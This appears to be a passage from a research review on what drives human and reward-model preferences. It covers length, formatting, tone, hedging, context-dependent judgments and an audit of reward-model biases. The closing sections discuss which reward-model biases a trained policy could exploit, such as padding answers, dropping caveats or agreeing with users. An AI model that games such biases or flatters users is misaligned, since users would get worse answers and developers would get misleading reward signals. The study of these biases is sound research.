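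Since the words were identical, the information in them can't explain the difference between readers and listeners. Readers can see at a glance that one answer is longer and may take this as a sign of effort, whereas listeners have to listen to every sentence. Listeners may also take in less of a long answer, so the extra information would be worth less to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the value of length depends partly on whether people read or hear the answer.

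Changing the medium also changed which response people preferred. Readers and listeners agreed on the better response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because even two groups of readers would disagree about close pairs. To check for a real effect, Broukhim and colleagues fitted a model that let the medium shift preferences by a different amount for each prompt, and it fitted significantly better than a model with the same shift for every prompt. There was no general shift towards one kind of response.

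Disagreements between text and audio were most common for prompts that make sense only after the previous turn of the conversation. The preferred response changed for 68% of these, compared with 35% of prompts that stand alone. When participants explained their choices, readers more often mentioned "detail", and listeners more often mentioned "help" and "user". Broukhim and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners judge whether a response helps the user, while readers examine its content more closely. The recordings used text written to be read, so answers written for speech might produce different preferences.

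Length has a positive effect on average in all these studies, but the size of the effect varies widely. Length mostly acts as a proxy for content. The effect is stronger in text, which suggests that some readers also reward an answer for looking long.

### Formatting on Arena

Formatted answers tend to be longer, so Arena tries to separate the effects of formatting and length when it ranks language models. The method comes from *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site as Chatbot Arena.

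Arena's ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has one strength, β, for all its responses. LMSYS added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \textstyle\sum_s \gamma_s z_s\big), \qquad z_s = \text{norm}\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{s_A + s_B}\right)$$

*s_A* and *s_B* are the amounts of one style feature in the two responses, such as the number of tokens or bold phrases. Dividing their difference by their sum makes it proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The "norm" step puts all the features on a comparable scale. The regression estimates the strengths β and the style weights γ together, so a model's estimated strength no longer includes any advantage from longer answers.

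LMSYS ran the regression with all the features and with subsets of them. These are the weights.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, one unit more of length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, while one unit more of lists gives it less than 51%. Adding length to the regression cuts the weight on lists by almost three quarters, but adding formatting barely changes the weight on length. Most of the apparent preference for lists on Arena therefore overlaps with a preference for longer answers.

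This seems to conflict with the previous section, where Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting gained 19 points on Arena at equal length. But they compared responses that differed clearly in formatting without accounting for which model wrote them. If stronger models also format more, part of the 19 points reflects better answers. The LMSYS regression removes that part by including a separate strength for each model. It also splits the effect of formatting among three kinds that usually occur together, so each weight looks small. Even one more unit of all three gives only a 52% chance of winning, which suggests that formatting itself has a modest effect on the average Arena visitor.

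Small weights can still change a ranking in which many models are nearly tied. When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place overall and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On the harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

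The regression fits a single weight γ for each feature across all prompts, so it assumes that a list has the same effect in a recipe as in a love poem. It therefore can't test whether people value formatting alike in every context. A version with a separate γ for each type of prompt could, given enough votes for each type.

A control of this kind can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. Controlling for length takes away some of the credit for the steps. The correction can be large. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, concise GPT-4 answers had a length-corrected win rate of 35% on AlpacaEval, but people who compared them directly with ordinary answers preferred the concise answer only 11% of the time. The corrected figure estimates what the win rate would be if length didn't matter,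 so the two needn't agree. Still, a developer who relied on it might conclude that users like short answers far more than they do.

Other rankings control for more features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and Markdown, since a user may vote against an answer that took too long to appear. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emoji and a five-level rating of how positive a response sounds. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) warn in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that such analyses are observational, so positive answers may also be better ones.

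Researchers would have to show people the same content with and without formatting to find out whether they like formatting for itself. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and Markdown for this reason. Whatever the trials find, people are unlikely to value formatting in every context, because headings and tables have no equivalent in speech. In text, its usefulness depends on what the reader is doing, as it did for the cook and the hostel manager. Some readers do seem to have a settled taste for lists or for paragraphs, as the previous section described, so some people probably have a preference about formatting itself, while others value it because it helps them find content.

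### Tone

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for simple effects of length, sentiment and politeness in HH-RLHF and found very little. Preferred texts were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones. Being preferred had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with the number of politeness markers. None of the three features would be much use on its own for predicting which response was preferred.

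The figures may understate the effect of tone. The texts averaged about 950 characters, which suggests that they included the conversation before the final response. Both responses in a pair follow the same conversation, so a warm or rude final response would change the whole text's score only slightly.

A correlation near zero can also hide strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Suppose people want warmth in a response about a bereavement and dislike it just as strongly in a response about a tax form. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, warmth will show no overall correlation with winning, even though it matters in every pair.

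Oprea and Bâra's second result may be an example. They trained reward models on the text plus a few measured features. For their best model, adding length raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.77. Adding length, toxicity, refusals and the similarity between prompt and response raised it to 0.84. They conclude that features with weak effects on their own become useful when combined with one another and with the text. But they added features without testing the combinations separately, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from preferences that depend on context.

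Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects of tone in PRISM-X. They had GPT-5.4 score every response from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences), specificity (concrete advice that fitted the user) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions instead of hedging).

The table shows what one more point on each trait does when the other three are equal. The odds ratios are for being chosen from the four opening responses, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. The other columns show the change in the final rating out of 100.

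| Trait | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal length | Change in rating | Change in rating at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.57 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Sycophancy | 1.15 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Controlling for length weakens the effects of specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking, especially in the opening choice, where the effect of relationship-seeking is no longer statistically significant. But about four fifths of each effect on the ratings remains. People rated flattering and friendly conversations higher even when they were neither longer nor more specific than the others. In this experiment, tone is more like a preference in its own right than length or formatting is.

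Specificity mattered most. Specific answers tend to be longer, so a regression that includes only length would attribute some of the effect of useful detail to length. But length still had a large effect in the opening choice when the regression included specificity. Either people like length a little for itself, or a score from 1 to 10 misses some of the content they value.

The trait scores depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. When it scored 50 conversations three times, the scores agreed closely, but consistent scores can still be wrong. A response that agrees with the user may simply be correct, and telling this from flattery requires knowledge of the subject.

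It is less certain whether these effects hold in every context. Participants' conversations covered four domains: subjects of their own choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues allowed for differences in average ratings between these domains, but estimated a single effect of each trait across all four. The fine-tuned models, which were more flattering, friendly and specific, kept their advantage in every domain, including emotional wellbeing, which their training data did not include. That is indirect evidence of a general preference, but the advantage could come from flattery in one domain and from specificity in another. All four domains are also conversational, and friendliness may not matter to someone who wants a database query corrected.

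Simulated users are a poor substitute for people when measuring the preference for relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold its own conversations with the four models. GPT-4o rewarded specificity and length about as much as people did, but it did not reward relationship-seeking. Among people, each additional point of relationship-seeking raised the odds of a top ranking by 29% before controlling for length. Studies that use language models as judges could therefore miss a preference that people have.

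The higher ratings for flattery and friendliness came from conversations of a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry that people would be worse off if models showed more of both traits over months of use, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

### Hedging

Opinionatedness had almost no effect in PRISM-X. A more opinionated opening response was, if anything, slightly less likely to be chosen. After the full conversation, one more point of opinionatedness at equal length raised the odds of being ranked first by 7% but did not change the ratings. Because the effect is small and changes sign between measures, it gives little support to the idea that people generally prefer confident answers.

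It also doesn't show that people are indifferent to hedging. The score combines whether a response takes a side with how certain it sounds, and people may judge these differently. A response can refuse to take sides on abortion while stating the law with complete confidence, or recommend a restaurant firmly while warning that its opening hours may have changed. As with the hedging features in the previous section, a single score can average opposite preferences. The responses in PRISM-X were least opinionated on controversial topics, where users often want a balanced answer.

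A short calculation shows when a hedge about a fact ought to be welcome. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, acting on a wrong answer costs *c*, and checking the answer costs *k*. If a hedge leads the user to check, and checking always reveals the truth, the hedge is worth having when

$$(1-p)\,c > k$$

If an answer is 90% likely to be right and takes five minutes to check, a hedge that prompts the user to check it is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes of the user's time. A mistake about a film's running time will rarely meet that threshold, while one about the dose of a medicine nearly always will. The time needed to check and the harm from a mistake both depend on the user's situation, so a sensible preference about hedging belongs to the prompt-dependent part of a reward. It also depends on how reliable the answer is, which can't be determined from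 the prompt or the wording.

People who vote on an answer as soon as they have read it can't easily apply this rule, because they haven't yet acted on the answer and many of them can't tell whether it is right. A confident mistake can then win as many votes as a confident correct answer, and a justified warning looks like weakness. This could explain the mild preference for confidence that Findeis and colleagues found on Arena, even if a day later the same people would have been grateful for the warning.

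An experiment could test this by asking people whether they prefer a confident or hedged wording of the same answer, both before and after they learn whether the answer was correct. If they switched to the hedged version only when the answer was wrong, their earlier dislike of hedging would have been a guess about the quality of the content. If they still preferred the confident version of a wrong answer, they would seem to value confident wording for itself.

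## Which judgments belong to a particular task?

The value of a hedge, like that of many other qualities, depends on what the user is doing. A code change is good if it fixes a bug without breaking anything else, but that standard doesn't apply to a joke. Researchers can test how task-specific such standards are by comparing what predicts success in different fields of work, or by keeping the responses fixed and changing what the user needs.

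### Judgments recorded in seven fields

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts whose reception was already on record, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected and stories that readers voted up, rather than responses that people were asked to choose between. Most of its 317 million judgments come from totals of votes and other engagement, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

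The dataset contains 42 prediction tasks, and the comparisons between fields use the 28 for which there is a fully trained model. Most tasks ask whether a single text succeeded, not which of two answers to a prompt is better. The paper divides the preference for a text *X* into four parts:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

*V* is what a program can check, and *A* is what a language model can score using a written rubric. *T* is the shared preference that only a model trained on the judgments captures, and ε is noise and personal taste.

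To measure the parts, Spangher and colleagues trained three predictors for each task. One uses only the program checks, and another uses the checks and the rubric scores. The third, the full model, is a Llama model with eight billion parameters trained on the texts themselves, with or without the scores, whichever works better. The share of predictable preference that can be stated is then

$$\text{stated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{checks and rubric}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full model}} - 0.5}$$

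The formula divides each predictor's improvement over chance by the full model's. For votes on stories written for a Reddit forum, the AUC is 0.609 with program checks, 0.665 with the rubric added and 0.792 for the full model. Program checks therefore capture 37% of the predictable preference, and checks and rubric together capture 57%. The difference between these two shares is the verifiability gap. The remaining 43%, which only the full model captures, is the articulability gap.

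### How the criteria were found

Four automatic methods generated the criteria, mostly by showing a language model successful and unsuccessful texts and asking how they differed. The table lists some of the strongest criteria.

| Outcome | Checked by a program | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Code change accepted into a project | No test that used to pass now fails | The message explains what changed and why |
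| Votes for a story | Paragraphing and action verbs suggest a rising plot | Images and tones contrast deliberately, and the text reads aloud without stumbles |
| Mathematics answer accepted by the person who asked | Formulas are correct | Every inference is justified, and the argument is brief and clear |

Surprisingly, the correctness checks in the mathematics row barely predict which answer the asker accepts. Their AUC is at most 0.55, compared with about 0.65 for the stated criteria. Most of the competing answers may be correct, or the checks may be too crude to catch the errors that matter.

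A gap could also appear because the search missed good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate the missing value with a technique that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

$$\text{value still missing} \le G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

*G* is the AUC gained in the last round of searching, and μ is the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round gained 0.01 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.007. The formula assumes that later discoveries are worth no more than the latest ones.

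That assumption can fail, as it did for papers that a conference selected for special presentation. The last round gained nothing, so the estimated value of undiscovered criteria was zero, yet adding criteria from rival search methods raised the AUC by 0.04. Across 13 tasks, adding criteria from rival methods and allowing for undiscovered ones together cut the average unstated share from 38% to 21%.

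### Which criteria are spurious?

The full model might also predict outcomes from features irrelevant to quality, which would make the gap look too large. Spangher and colleagues use three kinds of test to find such features. First, they scramble the words of each text and score it again. A criterion meant to measure the quality of an argument should no longer predict the outcome, so if it still does, it must be measuring length or vocabulary. Second, they compare texts with the same date, venue or topic. If a criterion predicts nothing within these groups, it predicted outcomes only because it was correlated with the date, venue or topic. Finally, they use a language model to classify each criterion by whether it concerns the quality of the work or the circumstances in which someone collected, selected or presented it.

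If a spurious feature occurs in more than 60% of the texts, they compare only texts with similar amounts of it. They delete features that are easy to remove, such as signatures and web links. For the rest, they estimate how much of a model's score the spurious features can predict and subtract that part.

To check the tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They also planted a criterion that was described as judging how well a joke ends but actually detected the mark. Its AUC was 0.70 overall but 0.50 once the mark was held constant. The tests flagged this criterion and none of 112 genuine ones. But the statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68 other criteria on the spurious list for jokes, and the language model's verdict decided the remaining 62.

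In practice, "spurious" often means that a language model did not classify the feature as part of quality. Spangher and colleagues accept that no statistic can settle whether a feature is spurious. Their list of spurious features for conference papers includes grammatical slips and unidiomatic English. These errors have little bearing on whether the research is sound, but an editor would reasonably count them as flaws.

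### Results by field

On average, checks and criteria capture 61% of the predictable preference in peer review and creative writing, and between 85% and 89% in the other fields. The next table shows one task from each field. All but the law task concern popularity with a community.

| Field | What the models predict | Captured by programs (%) | Captured by programs and rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
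| Coding | Votes for answers on Stack Overflow | 61 | 92 |
| Law and policy | Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 64 | 88 |
| Journalism | Most-read BBC articles | 53 | 86 |
| Humour | Votes for jokes on Reddit | 52 | 85 |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers on Math Stack Exchange | 40 | 74 |
| Academia | How often other papers cite a paper | 50 | 58 |
| Creative writing | Votes for stories on Reddit | 37 | 57 |

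Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the best criteria for jokes were whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal and whether people would want to share it. A language model has read enough jokes to judge the second, but a person given the same rubric might struggle, so whether a rubric has put a judgment into words depends on who reads it.

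The unstated shares are probably too high, because they come from comparing the full model's score, before the subtraction for spurious features, with that of the criteria from Spangher and colleagues' own search. Using the rival criteria and allowing for undiscovered ones lowers the unstated share for stories from 43% to 27% and eliminates the gap for BBC articles. In a separate analysis of 13 tasks, the full model still beat the stated criteria after the subtraction in only three: predicting story votes, citations and, by a narrow margin, whether a federal agency agreed with a public comment.

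The subtraction also removes real quality that happens to accompany a spurious feature, as when a longer story is a better one, so the other ten results don't prove that their gaps are false. But the evidence that something in the judgments is hard to put into words is much stronger for stories and citations than for the other fields. Even for those two, the evidence shows only that automatic methods failed to put it into words, because no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study.

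In some tasks, several texts answer the same question or writing prompt, so comparing them is closer to comparing a preference pair. When the full model and the criteria picked different stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. The full model picked the human favourite more often than the criteria did in 13 of 16 such tasks.

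### Do the same criteria recur?

Spangher and colleagues compared criteria between related tasks within the same field. They ranked the criteria by how well each predicted one outcome, then compared that ranking with the ranking for another outcome. For two outcomes of public comments on federal rules, the rankings correlated at 0.76. For academic papers, the rankings for being selected by experts and being cited correlated at only 0.47. Two judgments of the same papers can therefore depend on noticeably different criteria, so "academic papers" is too broad to count as one task.

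This leaves open whether any criterion holds in all seven fields. Clear explanation is the most likely candidate, since versions of it appear among the top criteria for both code and mathematics. Two annotators also often noted clear writing, a twist or a novel idea in texts that scored high under the full model but not under the stated criteria. A proper test would score texts from every field on the same criterion and check whether its effect has the same sign in each, as Movva and colleagues did with 12 features of chat responses.

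The best evidence that communities weigh the same criteria differently comes from the decisions of Reddit moderators. Spangher and colleagues used checks and criteria to predict which posts moderators would remove from four forums devoted to books, television and long stories. With a single set of weights for all four forums, the AUC was 0.606. With separate weights, the AUC ranged from 0.696 for the *Game of Thrones* forum to 0.837 for the one about books. The criteria and the judge stayed the same, so much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was a difference in weights.

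That result doesn't extend to every subdivision of a field. In eight other tasks, separate models for federal agencies, story genres or research areas did no better than a shared model, partly because each had less data to learn from. When the researchers searched for new criteria within each of 14 agencies, an agency's own criteria helped no more than those found for other agencies.

A judgment can also depend on what else the field has produced. For citations, the researchers gave the criteria-based model a crude memory of other papers, which recorded how well the most similar ones had done. This memory alone predicted citations better than the criteria did, with an AUC of 0.739 against 0.627, and adding it to the criteria closed 46% of the gap. Adding the same kind of memory did not improve predictions for jokes. A paper's appeal seems to depend partly on its place among other papers,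 which a rubric applied to one paper at a time can't assess.

### What can be stated is not always universal

The division into *V*, *A* and *T* concerns how people can express a preference, so it doesn't separate the universal part of a preference from the task-specific part. A rule about software tests is easy to state and check but doesn't apply to poems. A liking for sentences with a pleasing rhythm may be hard to define, yet apply to poems, speeches and perhaps bug reports.

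The division also does not correspond to the prompt-free and prompt-dependent parts of a reward. A program can count an answer's words without seeing the prompt, and it can check a 50-word limit the same way, even though that limit appears only in the prompt. The full model's advantage could likewise come from a style that readers like everywhere or from a subtle sense of what readers on one forum want. To separate these, researchers would have to change the request while keeping the answer the same.

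### Four styles and a prompt for each

Zhou and Li built their benchmark, RMGAP, to make that change. They start from a request and have language models write four responses in different styles. Five scales define each style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the text is organised. Each scale has five levels, and any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total.

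A language model then reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response is the best choice. For a request to define armed robbery, one response is a terse legal definition and another is a long, chatty explanation. The prompt for the first comes from someone preparing documents for a criminal case, and the prompt for the second from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The mathematics and code responses passed automatic correctness checks, so the choice among them should depend only on style.

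A reward model that ignores the prompt scores 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing among all four options. One of the 24 models tested, RM-Mistral-7B, got almost exactly those scores.

| Model | Pairs (%) | Best of four (%) | Same ranking for all three wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7 | 39.3 | 60.4 |

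The Skywork model's accuracy of 70% does not mean that it adapted to the prompt for 70% of pairs. Each pair of responses is judged under two prompts, and a model that keeps the same favourite under both is right only once. If the Skywork model never reversed its preference in the wrong direction, it reversed it correctly for 40% of pairs and kept the same favourite for the other 60%. It was more accurate on chat and safety, at about 73%, than on reasoning, at 66%. Zhou and Li suggest that worked solutions leave less room for style, so the differences are harder to detect.

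The much larger Qwen model matched Skywork's accuracy but usually changed its ranking when the same need was worded differently. These changes are not evidence of task-specific judgment, because the right answer stayed the same.

Zhou and Li don't report how often people choose the intended response, so some of the missing 30 points may come from ambiguous items. The prompts describe the user's situation more fully than most people would, which probably makes the task easier than judging ordinary requests.

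### Inferring the context before judging

When a request leaves out the user's situation, a reward model's scores depend on an assumption about it. In Gârbacea's example, a software engineer fixing live code and a student new to the idea might type the same question but need different explanations. Training on pooled preference data mixes such cases.

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues proposed splitting the judgment into two steps, in which a system first infers the context and then judges the responses within it. Let *g_c* be the correct reward gap in the true context *c*. A hat marks a model's estimate, so ĉ is the context it infers and ĝ is its estimate of the gap. The total error then has an upper limit:

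$$|g_c - \hat g_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |g_c - \hat g_c| + |\hat g_c - \hat g_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the context. The second is how much its judgment changes because it inferred the wrong context. In the egg example, suppose the short text should be 2 points ahead for the cook. The model would put it 1.5 points ahead for a cook, but it wrongly assumes she is a hostel manager and puts it 1.5 points behind. The two terms are 0.5 and 3, so most of the error comes from inferring the wrong context. Asking the cook why she wants to know would therefore help her much more than training the model to judge better within each context.

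The best level of detail for a context isn't obvious. With no context, there is nothing to infer, but the judgment may be impossible. If the context were as detailed as "the preferred response is this one", the judgment would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues hope that an intermediate level of detail, such as a sentence about the user's purpose, can settle many judgments at once.

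The pairs with reversing preferences supply the context, so they test only the second step. Without the context, every model scores about 50%. Given a description of the user's situation as context, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter reward model reached 75%, and a version fine-tuned on such examples reached 96%. People agreed with the intended answer in 95 of 100 examples. The fine-tuned model was much less accurate on a separate dataset of the same general kind that was not used in the fine-tuning, but context still raised its accuracy there from 52% to 79%.

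Reward models can also ignore context in their input, as UltraRM did when the added instruction was a request for nonsense. Another instruction was a request for bad examples, with higher ratings for poor responses, so a model that followed it would disagree with most of the original human choices. UltraRM still agreed with 72% of them, and the fine-tuned model agreed with 52%.

Supplying a context helps much less with ordinary preference data. It raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 84% to 87% on RewardBench, where the researchers wrote a context for each category of test. For Arena, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, and accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. Accuracy rose to 91% when GPT-4 also saw which response the visitor had preferred, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the answer. The small gain without it could mean that most Arena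 votes don't depend on missing context, or that GPT-4 guessed badly. Asking the visitors what they had wanted would help distinguish these explanations.

Past choices can also reveal some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 choose responses as each user would. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model predicted 53% of the choices. It predicted 64% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. The profile inferred from 32 choices therefore gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile did.

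Real users' preferences are likely to be harder to infer than those of five invented users with fixed tastes. Gârbacea argues that the same person wants different answers when exploring a subject and when making an urgent decision. A reward model could use a profile of someone's past choices to predict that they usually like detail, but the profile wouldn't show that they are in the middle of cooking and need a quick answer.

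## Does the shared part carry most of the exploitable biases?

No study appears to have measured how much of the exploitable bias lies in the part of a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt and how much lies in the part that does. Length and hedging seem to suggest that the most exploitable biases are in the prompt-free part, since a policy can add words or drop caveats on any subject. But some of the largest errors measured in recent reward models appear only when the user's message changes, and even length can raise the reward on one task and lower it on another.

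### An audit of five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for five biases. Three are from Skywork's second series, one built on Llama and two on Qwen, and a fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI. These four ranked at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so they can show when a feature outweighs correctness.

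The length test uses the school mathematics solutions described in the first section. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one about as long as the concise version. The last column gives the result after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Wordy correct solution (%) | Wordy, after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
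| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the solutions are of similar length, so its 84% on wordy solutions reflects a preference for length rather than an ability to judge the mathematics. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lose 8 to 25 points when the correct solution is wordy. Their developers curated the training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Some of the penalty may be justified, because an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the wordy versions and could have introduced mistakes.

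The same newer models don't penalise length everywhere. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, they gave longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those figures mix responses to different prompts. Among 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval request, the three Skywork models still tended slightly to score longer ones higher, with average correlations of 0.07 to 0.13. Among 64 solutions to the same mathematics problem, the correlations were close to zero. No fixed bonus or penalty per word could produce all these results. The models may treat length differently in mathematics, which they can detect from the response alone, or they may reward length only up to a point.

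To test hedging, Fein and colleagues changed "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. On school mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

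Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score, although the warning was justified and should have raised it. The effect depended heavily on the questions. The Allen Institute model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 6% of the time in school mathematics and 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with believable wrong answers.

The position test came in two forms. In the first, which used multiple-choice questions, the correct answer appeared at A, B, C and D in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 1 to 17 points for the newer models, depending on the dataset, and 15 to 28 for DeBERTa. In the second, the user's message listed the options in a sentence and the response gave one of them. Moving the correct option from first to last changed the accuracy of the Llama-based Skywork model by 24 points on mathematics but not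 at all on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues extended the question with a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63 | 60 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43 | 84 |
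| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24 | 96 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58 | 99.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31 | 89 |

An ideal model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. A score below 100 in the second column complicates the first, because if a model abandons a correct answer even when the user endorses it, the extra sentence must be affecting its judgment in some way besides encouraging agreement. The larger Qwen-based model did this only 4% of the time, so most of its 24% is probably real sycophancy. DeBERTa's 63% is much harder to interpret.

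The last test looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. For each response, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable language model *m* found the text, compared with other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y\mid x), \qquad s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A high value means the text is more typical of *m* than of the others. They calculated this for ten language models on 4,800 responses and correlated it with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had some correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including those built on Llama, while the three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the much older Llama 2. Since newer language models also tend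 to write better answers, part of the apparent preference for style may be a preference for quality.

### Which biases a linear correction reduced

A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state *h*, and a final layer converts that into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to each bias. For hedging, they averaged the hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction *p*, the correction is

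$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α = 1, variation along *p* no longer affects the score. Suppose hedged answers lie 3 units further along *p* than plain ones, and each unit lowers the reward by half a point. Hedging then lowers the reward by 1.5 points before the correction and by nothing after it. The correction also removes any useful information along *p*.

The correction worked best for hedging. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to almost zero, and no model kept a penalty above 2 points. After the correction, the models still tended to prefer plain answers on questions they got right, but they mostly preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. For length, the correction brought wordy solutions closer to concise ones in every model, though only slightly in the Llama-based Skywork model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length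 correction and did not change with the hedging correction. For position, the correction greatly improved DeBERTa's results on multiple-choice questions but helped some of the other models little or not at all.

A related experiment shows that the correction can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. The Skywork model's response to confident wording had evidently contained some information about correctness.

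Sycophancy was hard to correct. On BigBench, the larger Qwen-based model accepted wrong suggestions 16% of the time after the correction, down from 36.5%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%. The Allen Institute model got worse on both measures on school mathematics. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is a reasonable use of evidence, and a single direction for agreement can't separate reasonable agreement from sycophancy.

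Fein and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the hidden states, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier. The first classifier detected length and hedging well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 1.00. The second did little better than chance on hedging but could still detect length in some models. For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with an incorrect one, and even the first classifier mostly failed.

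They put model-specific style in the same resistant group as sycophancy, but the evidence for this is weaker. The first classifier detected style moderately well, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction reduced these to between 0.53 and 0.62. The results for position, which they call a simple bias, are not very different.

### Which biases can be read from the response alone

The easily corrected biases are only partly the same as the prompt-free ones. Length and hedging are both easily corrected and prompt-free, and sycophancy is neither. But Fein and colleagues class bias toward an option's position in the user's message as correctable, even though that position can't be seen in the response. They class model-specific style as resistant, though it is mostly visible in the response.

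| Bias | Where the feature can be seen | Linear correction in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Response | Reduced it, by varying amounts |
| Formatting | Response | Not tested |
| Hedging | Response | Nearly removed the penalty |
| Letter of the chosen option | Response | Mixed |
| Place in a list written by the user | Prompt and response together | Mixed |
| Model-specific style | Mostly the response | Judged unsuitable |
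| Agreement with the user | Prompt and response together | Traded one error for another |
| Penalty for refusing a harmful request | Prompt and response together | Not tested |

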